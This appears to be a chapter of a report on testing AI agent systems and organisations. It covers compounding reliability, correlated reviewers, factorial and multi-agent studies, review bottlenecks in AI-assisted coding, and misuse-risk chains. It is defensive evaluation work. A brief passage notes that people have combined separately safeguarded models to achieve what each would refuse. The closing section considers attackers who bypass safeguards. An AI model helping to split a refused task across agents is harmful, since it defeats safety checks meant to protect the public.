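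Without the assumption of independence, the ten test results show only that overall success lies between 50% and 95%. If all ten steps fail on the same 5% of tasks, the system succeeds on the other 95%. If no two steps fail on the same task, the system fails on 50% of them. Shared errors therefore raise the success rate of a chain of steps, because they concentrate the failures in fewer tasks.

Checks and retries can greatly raise the success rate. The table is based on the assumptions that a check never rejects correct work and that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt.

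| Set-up | Overall success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
| A perfect check at the end and one retry of the whole task | 84% |
| A check after each step that catches 80% of errors, and one retry of the step | 89% |
| A perfect check after each step and one retry of the step | 97.5% |

In the last row, a step fails only if both attempts fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time. In the row above, it succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8% of the time. Checking each step also takes fewer step attempts than checking at the end. With perfect checks, retrying single steps takes about 10.5 attempts per task on average, and retrying whole tasks takes about 14.

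A retry helps only if the failure was partly a matter of chance. If a step fails on 5% of tasks because the model lacks a fact it needs, the second attempt will fail too, and the system's success rate stays at 60%. Testers therefore need to know whether a part's failures repeat on the same task, which an average success rate doesn't show.

### Whether failures repeat

Rabanser and colleagues measure this with *outcome consistency*. If p_t is the success rate on task t over repeated runs, and there are T tasks, then

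outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Retries help an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task, which has a consistency of 0.25, but not one that always solves the same three quarters of the tasks, which has a consistency of 1. Using only a few runs per task makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs, the agent with a true consistency of 0.25 would score about 0.40 on average.

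The Princeton group ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Outcome consistency was low throughout, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Retries can fix this kind of failure if something detects it.

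The easiest way to detect failures is to ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that work they rate at 80% is right about 80% of the time. But the ratings only help decide which work to retry if failures get lower ratings than successes. For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives its failures and successes the same rating. Models generally got better at rating failures lower on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

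The researchers also combine consistency, confidence and robustness (to faults, format changes and rewording) into one reliability score. They leave safety violations out of the average, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise look excellent. Over 24 months of releases, the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

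These results support testing reliability separately from accuracy, but a high score for outcome consistency doesn't show that an agent succeeds, because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Some of the smaller models may also fail the same tasks every time. Each benchmark used only one harness, so the same models could get different results with another.

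### Two reviewers

In a chain, every step has to succeed. Reviewers work the other way round, because a fault gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% get through. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

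share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of ρ = 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent reviewers. Testing each reviewer separately measures m but not ρ.

The correlation matters most when both reviewers are copies of one model. They have the same training, so they are likely to have the same blind spots, and they disagree only because of random sampling or different prompts. Liu and Han's coding tests give some indirect evidence of this. Swapping the model typically changed the outcome of twice as many hard tasks as rerunning the same configuration did, so copies of one model succeed and fail on the same tasks more often than two different models do. However, some of the extra disagreement between different models arises because one is better than the other.

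The same problem arises when a model reviews a patch written by another copy of itself. The misunderstanding that caused a fault can also lead the reviewer to judge the faulty code correct. A reviewer that caught 80% of faults in a test using human programmers' mistakes may catch far fewer of those made by its own model.

A company can measure the overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. The planted faults should resemble the ones the agent makes. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted faults and both miss 13 of them, the correlation between their misses is (0.13 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.56. If the overlap is large, a different kind of check will usually help more than another copy of the same reviewer. For example, a test that submits an empty password to the login page doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code.

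In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect layers of protection around AI agents to be robust under the same condition, that the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. They also see an advantage in agents that are copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. A system designer may therefore have to choose between agents that work together easily and agents that catch one another's mistakes.

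### Testing combinations

Testers can run the combinations instead of assuming that the parts combine in a simple way. A *factorial design* extends the crossed design for models and harnesses to any number of components. Each component is a factor, its alternatives are the factor's levels, and the testers run every combination of levels on the same tasks.

Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, present software for doing this and a trial of it on a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which the system has to find among about 500. The researchers varied three factors:

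- Retrieval had three levels: no search, a search that passes on the top two paragraphs, and a search that finds twelve and has a language model pick the best two.
- The answering model was gemma3-4b, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, from smallest to largest.
- A placebo step was on or off, and returned the answer unchanged either way.

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Lukassen and colleagues ran each on 50 questions, and a separate model graded the 900 answers as wrong (0), partly right (1) or right (2). They estimated the interactions with the same kind of formula as in the crossed design for models and harnesses, plus a term for differences in question difficulty. Because the grades are ordered categories rather than true quantities, they also fitted a model of the odds of getting a higher grade.

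Retrieval had the largest effect, raising the average from 0.75 with no search to 1.71 with the best search. The choice of model had a smaller effect, with averages ranging from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.51 for the largest. The two also interacted, as these averages show.

| Answering model | No search | Best search |
|---|---|---|
| gemma3-4b | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.13 | 1.78 |

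A team might start with the small model and no search, then test one improvement at a time. The larger model adds 0.77 and the better search adds 1.23. Adding both gains to the starting score of 0.36 predicts 2.36 for the improved system, which is more than the maximum score of 2. The actual score is 1.78. When the small model is given the right paragraphs, it can find most answers in them, so a larger model has little left to add. The maximum score explains part of the shortfall, but the interaction also appears in the statistical model of the odds, which has no such limit.

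The placebo had no detectable effect, as expected. Its two settings amount to a rerun of the same configuration, so any difference between their averages is due to chance. The largest such difference was 0.08. The interaction is far larger than that, but the two best combinations of model and retrieval differ by only about 0.03, so they are effectively tied.

When the researchers shuffled the grades at random 500 times, the analysis reported false effects 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Two experts who graded 61 of the answers agreed with the grading model about as well as with each other, though short factual answers are easier to grade than tone or helpfulness. The software flagged the p-values from the main analysis as unstable, so the sizes of the effects are better evidence than their stated significance.

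Factorial testing quickly gets expensive. Ten components with three options each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. Lukassen and colleagues plan to add designs that test only a chosen fraction of the combinations. This saves money but relies on most complicated interactions being negligible, so testers still have to decide which components are likely to affect one another.

### Adding parts to a working system

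A test of the whole system can also go out of date when someone adds a part that the tested tasks don't need. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by expanding a harness in stages and repeating the earlier tasks. Each expansion added tools, skills (written procedures that an agent can look up) or specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate work to. Everything the earlier tasks required stayed available. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools and 77% of the available specialist agents were irrelevant to any given task.

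The measure is *backward transfer*. Its plain version is the average of P_end − P_start over the earlier groups of tasks, weighted by group size, where P_start is the pass rate on a group when it first appears and P_end is the pass rate on the same tasks with the full harness. A negative value means the agent has become worse at old tasks. The largest fall was 34.7%, for the coding agent Codex running GPT-5 with a growing pool of specialist agents, on tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam.

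The 34.7% fall must be relative, because Codex passed only about 4% to 5% of these tasks in the first place. Ke and colleagues also call their measure relative in the main text, although the formula in their appendix is a plain difference. A drop in the pass rate from 6% to 4%, for example, is 2 percentage points but 33% in relative terms. With at most 104 test tasks, the agent probably lost only a task or two per run. For growing sets of tools and skills, the largest falls were 5.3% and 4.0%. The paper's opening figure gives larger drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for agents. The study shows that additions can do harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

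Adding components can also improve performance. An agent passed 30.2% of a set of business tasks with the full range of tools released so far, and 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary for each task. With the full range, it used almost three times as many tokens. Extra skills made almost no difference, probably because a skill can't interfere with an agent's work until the agent looks it up.

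The execution records suggest how a larger pool of specialists hurts performance. When the lead agent failed a business task it had completed before, the more common cause was that it had stopped calling a specialist that contributed to its earlier success. It seldom failed because it had called a new, irrelevant one. Testing the dropped specialist alone would not have revealed the problem, because that specialist worked as well as before. After adding a tool or an agent, a company should therefore repeat a sample of the tasks its system could already do.

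### When more agents help

Adding agents can improve a system if the work divides well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study led by Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their results. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. Members of a decentralised team exchange messages directly, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between members. The researchers gave the single agents and the teams the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

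| Kind of task | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, centralised team | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, decentralised team | +9.2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game, all teams | −39% to −70% |

These changes are relative to the single agent's score. If that score were 40%, the change in the first row would raise it to about 72%, and the worst result in the last row would lower it to 12%.

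Agents can work on different parts of a financial analysis at the same time. In the planning tasks, each step depends on the one before, so every agent needs a record of the earlier steps. A single agent has the whole history in its context, while a team has to compress it into messages and loses detail. The team also has to divide its token budget. Four agents that share 100,000 tokens have 25,000 each, and they use some of those for messages. Kim and colleagues found that this disadvantage was greatest on tasks that required many tools.

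The researchers also found that extra agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent was already right more than 45% of the time. A stronger agent leaves fewer errors to fix, but the coordination overhead remains. The 45% threshold is an average from these benchmarks, not a general law. The researchers' statistical model is much better at choosing between designs than at predicting a score. It picked the best kind of team for 87% of the configurations they had held back to test it, but it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

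Checking had an effect similar to that in the ten-step calculation. By the researchers' measure, errors in the agents' working records grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, where the coordinator could stop a mistake before it reached the final answer.

Equal budgets make a comparison of designs fair, but a buyer may be willing to pay more for a team than for one agent. Kim and colleagues' results show whether a team is a better use of the same money, but not how much a team could achieve with a larger budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* argues that, where agents serve users, anyone who proposes a team should have to show that it is worth having. On the evidence so far, that is a reasonable rule for tasks that a single agent already does fairly well.

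### When the group can do what no member can

Testing the parts can also make a system look less capable than it is. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. No agent can produce the report alone, so each would fail a test of report-writing, although the group succeeds. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, since people have combined models, each with its own safeguards, to do what each alone would refuse.

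The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, extend this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that this capability could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Agents would pass each task to whichever one had the right skill or tool, and divide up tasks that were too hard for any one agent.

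They give economic and technical reasons. Using the most powerful model for everything is expensive, so businesses have an incentive to use cheaper, specialised agents. Different harnesses make agents good at different things, even when the underlying models are similar. Standard protocols let agents find one another and exchange work. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a better way to assign tasks across an existing network. It might not require a central coordinator, and agents have already coordinated without being told to.

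The network could also include people. If a person set the network's goals, the hypothesis would be trivial, because people with AI tools can already do most human tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count a network with human members only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents choose the goals and give people narrow jobs, such as physical work.

To support the hypothesis, groups of agents in a wide range of fields would have to routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These clusters are weaker evidence than solved tasks, since agents can exchange many messages without achieving anything.

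A fair test of collective intelligence resembles the test for synergy between a person and an AI system, which subtracts the best member's score from the group's. But the members in the financial example differ mainly in their tools. One agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter might write the report by itself, and then the group's success would be weak evidence of collective intelligence. The best single agent should therefore have all the group's tools and the same total budget.

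The hypothesis would be weaker if single agents under those conditions matched the groups, if groups gained only in a few fields, or if their advantage shrank as models improved. Some evidence already counts against it. Kim and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues in which the benefits of teams shrank as models improved. Kim and colleagues also found that teams did much worse than one agent at planning. Teams did better at financial analysis, but that is only one field.

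The case for a patchwork also rested partly on the limits of single models. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. AISI later estimated about 14 hours for the best models on cyber tasks, with a large token budget. If single models keep improving this quickly, one of them may become general before a network does. But better models also improve the networks that use them, so this trend doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

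Nobody can test every possible group of agents. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers would have to run each group many times. It also warns that agents adapt to one another's strategies, and that the agents and the links between them may change during deployment. Even thorough test results for a group may therefore no longer hold a month later.

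## How the surrounding organisation changes what the system achieves

Even when agents pass their tests, alone or in a team, the rules and procedures of the organisation they work in can prevent a correctly completed task from producing a result.

Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly in a test, and the shop then gives it 1,000 real ones.

- Data access: 200 requests concern orders in an old database that the agent can't read, which leaves 800.
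- Permissions: the agent may not pay out more than $200, and 120 of the 800 requests exceed that, which leaves 680.
- Safeguards: a fraud filter wrongly stops 5% of the rest, or 34 requests, which leaves 646.

If the agent handles 90% of those correctly, it settles about 581 of the 1,000 requests correctly, or 58%. The other 354 go to staff, and what happens to them depends on how many people are free, how skilled they are and what procedure they follow. The shop may have good reasons for the payment limit, which keeps the agent's mistakes small. A perfect model would raise the 58% only to about 65%, while connecting the old database would raise it to about 73% with the current model.

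### When review is full

AI can increase the amount of work to check much faster than a company can train people to check it. Suppose a team writes 20 software changes a week, its reviewers can check 22 and its release process can handle 30. The slowest stage limits the whole:

releases = min(writing, review, release) = min(20, 22, 30) = 20.

If an AI system doubles the number of changes a team writes each week from 20 to 40, but reviewers can check only 22, releases rise from 20 to 22 a week, or by 10%. The other 18 changes join a queue every week. After ten weeks, 180 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait about eight weeks for a reviewer.

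The team can do better if the people who write can also review. Suppose a change takes 15 hours to write and 5 to review, and the team has 400 hours a week, enough for 20 changes. If AI cuts the writing time to 7.5 hours, each change takes 12.5 hours and the team has time for 32. The release process then becomes the slowest stage and limits the team to 30, still 50% more than before. This requires 150 hours of review a week instead of 100. The team could also review less carefully or skip some reviews, which causes no problems at first.

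### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can check before someone merges it into the main code. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

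Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. A second estimate therefore compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level at the amount of use recorded in April 2026.

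Even the figure of 1.46 is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so someone who began a busy project might have taken up AI in the same month. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as an effect of the period rather than of AI. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with generous budgets and many new projects.

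Developers could also have met the target by splitting the same work into more pull requests, but the evidence is against this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output barely changed when the target was announced. Bigger pull requests don't prove that developers accomplished more, though, because coding agents tend to write longer code.

Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded mainly by automating review:

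| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the 89% applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%, and the total was much larger.

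The effect on quality is hard to judge. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Their estimate of the gain in output combines the effects of the tools and the new review procedure, so a company that bought the same tools but kept a human reviewer for every change would probably see a smaller increase.

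Thin human review also occurs outside this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at open-source projects and found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The median gap in review rates between pull requests with traceable AI use and the rest was 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. A few very active people may therefore account for most of it, and a company worried about unreviewed code could start by identifying them.

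### From lines of code to releases

Turning a pull request into a product takes more work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI at each stage from writing to release, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how their output changed over the next 30 weeks. The table gives the increases for weeks 21 to 30.

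| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% |
| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 35.9% | 109.1% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% |

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and interactive agents edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. They add commits equal to about another 34% of the developer's earlier output. The paper's headline results, which add together the effects of all three kinds of tool, are increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases.

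The first and last of these figures cover different tools. Demirer and colleagues have no estimate of how autonomous agents affect releases, because the agents can't publish releases themselves. The fair comparison is for the other two kinds of tool, where commits increased by about 140% and releases by about 30%, which is still a very large gap.

To explain it, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced and the human effort available at this one. If output at the previous stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, output at this stage is multiplied by

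[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without extra effort, as in the example of the full review queue. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3, fit the autocomplete results best. With these values, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by about 43%, but after five stages, from lines of code to releases, the increase is only 8%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

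Agents do better at the middle stages than this formula predicts, because they also help assemble commits and pull requests. Help at a late stage has fewer bottlenecks left to pass through, so a company that wants more releases may gain more from a modest testing or review tool than from a much faster coding tool.

The study gives fairly good evidence that AI has a causal effect on coding. In the same analysis, developers who took up GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, showed no lasting increase in commits. Developers who took up Docker, an ordinary programming tool, showed an increase of 23%, far below the 109% for interactive agents. These comparisons make it unlikely that the effect arises only because people adopt tools when they are about to be busy, though that could still explain some of it.

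The explanation for the small rise in releases is less certain. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone spent on review, so they infer the human bottleneck from the pattern. A count of releases also ignores their size. A project with monthly releases might put twice as many improvements into each one without changing the count. The company in He and colleagues' study did see its reviewers fall behind, but nobody has yet followed the same changes through writing, review and release.

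Publishing software doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it, either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or customers may not have found them yet. The marketplace data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the study excludes software that companies write for their own use.

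The two studies also differ on why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models are the main cause. The effect among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, but early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, but they couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a made-up release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The cause matters for planning because new staff benefit from a better model immediately but have to build up experience themselves.

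### A developer that measured itself

Anthropic's figures about its own research are self-reported and cover only one company. It rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but in its September system card it found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work used to take, and the stages follow one another. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the overall pace, the company would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. AI may well help with that part too, but a figure for the work Claude leads doesn't include that help.

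The share of work done by AI doesn't measure the difference AI made, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, and when everyone uses AI there is no group without it to compare with. Anthropic also measured itself, so its choice of scale and baseline needs an outside check. By contrast, He and colleagues had the advantage of independently analysing the records of the company they studied, and they could include developers who never adopted the tools.

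### Stages of testing in defence

Field data arrive only after a system is in use. To find a bottleneck earlier, an evaluator has to test the system in something like its intended setting. The US armed forces distinguish two kinds of test for this purpose, developmental and operational. According to the National Academies' report on the Air Force, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental tests check components, their integration and whether the system meets its technical requirements, while operational tests focus on tactics and on how people will use the system.

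For AI, CDAO, the US Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI, offers separate frameworks for testing models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operations. For the coding agent that repairs a login page, the four stages might look like this:

1. In the model test, the evaluators give the model sample faults and count correct repairs.
2. In the integration test, the agent works in a copy of the company's code with the real permissions. This would reveal that the sandbox blocks a package the test suite needs.
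3. In the human-system test, reviewers check the agent's patches with a normal workload, and the evaluators plant some faults to see how many get through.
4. In the operational test, ordinary staff use the agent for several weeks, and the evaluators measure how long it takes for a working repair to reach customers. A three-week wait for a release slot would show up here for the first time.

The early stages need few resources and remove systems that would fail anyway. But an organisation shouldn't wait until the end to study how people work with the system. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, recommends studying human-machine teaming, unexpected behaviour and calibrated trust while the design can still change, because problems found late lead to costly rework. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies.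 Reviewers waste time if they check every line from a nearly perfect agent, and they let faults through if they approve everything from a poor one.

A long operational test of commercial AI, such as a trial with human operators, may be out of date before it ends. A company could repeat the first two stages after every update, and the last two only when the update changes what people see or what the agent is allowed to do.

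### Realistic conditions and thresholds

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators access the system the same way its users do, with the same tools, filters and guardrails. If the system remembers earlier conversations, the test should include that memory. A refund agent that works well with a new customer might fail with one whose history contains a cancelled order and two earlier complaints.

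The test should also reproduce what tools return, but it must keep the agent away from live systems. These aims conflict because a simulated payment service may always respond correctly, while the real one sometimes times out. Singapore AISI lists missing tools and malformed outputs among the risks to consider, so an evaluator could build such faults into the simulation.

The scoring method should depend on how much freedom the agent has. If a procedure requires the refund agent to check identity before opening an account, the evaluator should score the exact order of its actions. For an open-ended task such as repairing code, requiring an exact sequence would penalise a good solution that used different steps, so Singapore AISI suggests checking milestones and the final state of the files.

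An organisation then has to decide what result is good enough. The guidance gives two ways to set a threshold. The first is to list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and to fix and retest the system whenever one occurs. This makes sense for a failure such as revealing one customer's address to another, but a system can pass the test and still fail too often in use. A system that fails on 1% of independent cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 10,000 customers a month, it would cause about 100 incidents. Guarding against rare but serious failures therefore requires very large tests, or permissions that make the failures impossible.

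The second way is to compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems. This avoids having to defend an absolute number, but the result, like a measure of uplift, depends on what the system is compared with. A new version that wrongly refuses 8% of valid refund requests is better than a previous version that refused 12%, but worse than staff who refuse 3%.

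### Model tests, attacks and ordinary use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried out a way to combine evidence from different settings in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing. Model tests use fixed prompts to confirm what a system can do. In red-teaming, people try to make the system break its rules, and in field tests, people use it for ordinary purposes.

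*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each of the three tasks was a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. TV Spoilers tested whether an application could discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner tested whether it respected a user's diet, and Pathfinder tested whether it invented facts about travel. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application couldn't pass by refusing to answer.

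NIST (2025) reports example risk scores for three of the applications on a scale up to 10, where higher is worse. The scores combine trained annotators' judgements with the opinions of the people who used the application.

| Level of testing | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
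| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For the first two applications, the model test gave the most favourable result and would have missed much of the risk that appeared when people used them. For the meal planner, the model test gave the least favourable result. The test's fixed prompts included awkward requests, such as one for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which ordinary users may seldom make. Because the direction of the difference varies, an evaluator can't correct a model test by adding a standard allowance for real use. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst score from the three levels of testing, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another.

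Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field test of the travel application, the risk score was 1.67 based on users' opinions and 3.06 based on annotators' judgements. A traveller who receives a plausible but false bus route has no reason to complain until the bus fails to arrive. Satisfaction surveys, which many companies rely on, would miss such errors. On TV Spoilers, the score from users was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from annotators.

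The pilot was small, and even trained annotators found its judgements difficult. In the first round, they answered 185 times that a rule had been broken, 445 times that it had not and 111 times that they couldn't tell. The field tests were also only partly realistic. NIST describes their conditions as "pseudo-real world", and testers who plan an imaginary trip risk nothing if the advice is wrong. ARIA's field tests are therefore closer to the human-system stage of the defence sequence than to an operational test in a working organisation.

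### Comparing one setting with another

The main objection to all these methods is that their results are hard to compare, whereas a standard benchmark at least gives every model the same tasks. NIST warns that comparing the columns of its scores is not meaningful, because each column combines a different application with a different task. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an open problem. If one hospital reports that an AI system saved its doctors 10% of their time and another reports 25% for a rival product, the difference may come from the patients, the staff or the records system. A buyer choosing between the products, or a regulator who wants one rule for both, learns little from the two figures.

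Evaluators can combine general and context-specific tests. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said the institute recognises the importance of both. The ARIA pilot covered harms that could occur in many sectors, such as misinformation, and later versions are meant to let each agency or industry adjust the scores to the risks it will accept. Hospitals could likewise use a shared set of cases to compare products and add local cases to help them make their own decisions.

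Singapore AISI calls for shared reporting standards. If two different hospitals reported under the same standards, a third could see which one it resembles. A useful report would describe the model and harness, and also how many reviewers the organisation has, what share of the work they check and what the system may do without approval.

It may also help to compare the difference between systems instead of their absolute scores. If two products run in the same hospital, with similar patients and staff, the difference between their scores is informative even if neither score would be the same elsewhere. But the size of an improvement can also vary between settings. In He and colleagues' study of code repositories that belonged to the same company and used the same tools, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically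 significant.

Standard benchmark scores are less comparable than they appear, since a different harness can change the order of the models. Their greater precision also applies to a narrower question. A company can't use a benchmark to work out how many more releases an agent will give it, and shouldn't assume that the 30% figure from GitHub will apply. It can measure how many changes its own people write, review and release each week, and find out which of those steps is already at capacity.

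## From capability to risk

Harm, like useful output, depends on several steps between the model and the final result, and the model's capability affects only some of them. A developer that has measured a dangerous capability still has to estimate how often people would try to misuse it, how often safeguards would stop them and how much damage would follow.

### A chain of four factors

Suppose that people try to use an AI system for a certain kind of attack 20 times a year. With the model's help, 30% of these attempts become workable. Of the workable ones, 10% get past the provider's safeguards, and 20% of those cause serious harm. The expected number of harmful events is

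20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12 a year,

or about one every eight years. Only the 0.3 measures capability. The table gives the result of changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Expected events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| A better model makes 60% of attempts workable | 0.24 |
| A perfect model makes every attempt workable | 0.4 |
| The safeguards stop working | 1.2 |
| Attempts rise from 20 to 2,000 | 12 |

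The number of attempts could rise a hundredfold because the provider cut its price or opened the same model to the public. Expected harm would then go from one event in eight years to one a month, but capability test scores would stay the same. The probability that an attempt succeeds can't exceed 1, so if it starts at 0.3, greater capability alone can multiply the risk by at most 3.3, while the number of attempts has no such ceiling. Capability matters far more when the probability starts near zero, since raising it from 0.001 to 0.3 multiplies the risk by 300.

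The factors can also be correlated, because a model that makes attacks easier will probably attract more attackers. Suppose the provider thinks two situations are equally likely: 10 attempts a year, of which 10% are workable, or 30 attempts, of which 50% are workable. The averages are still 20 attempts and 30%, but the expected number of workable attempts is (1 + 15)/2 = 8 instead of 6. The chain then gives 0.16 events a year, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by a quarter.

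### Where the numbers come from

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine chains of this kind for cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The work comes mainly from SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Each chain multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success to give an expected annual loss in dollars. None of the chains has a term for the AI provider's safeguards. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model.

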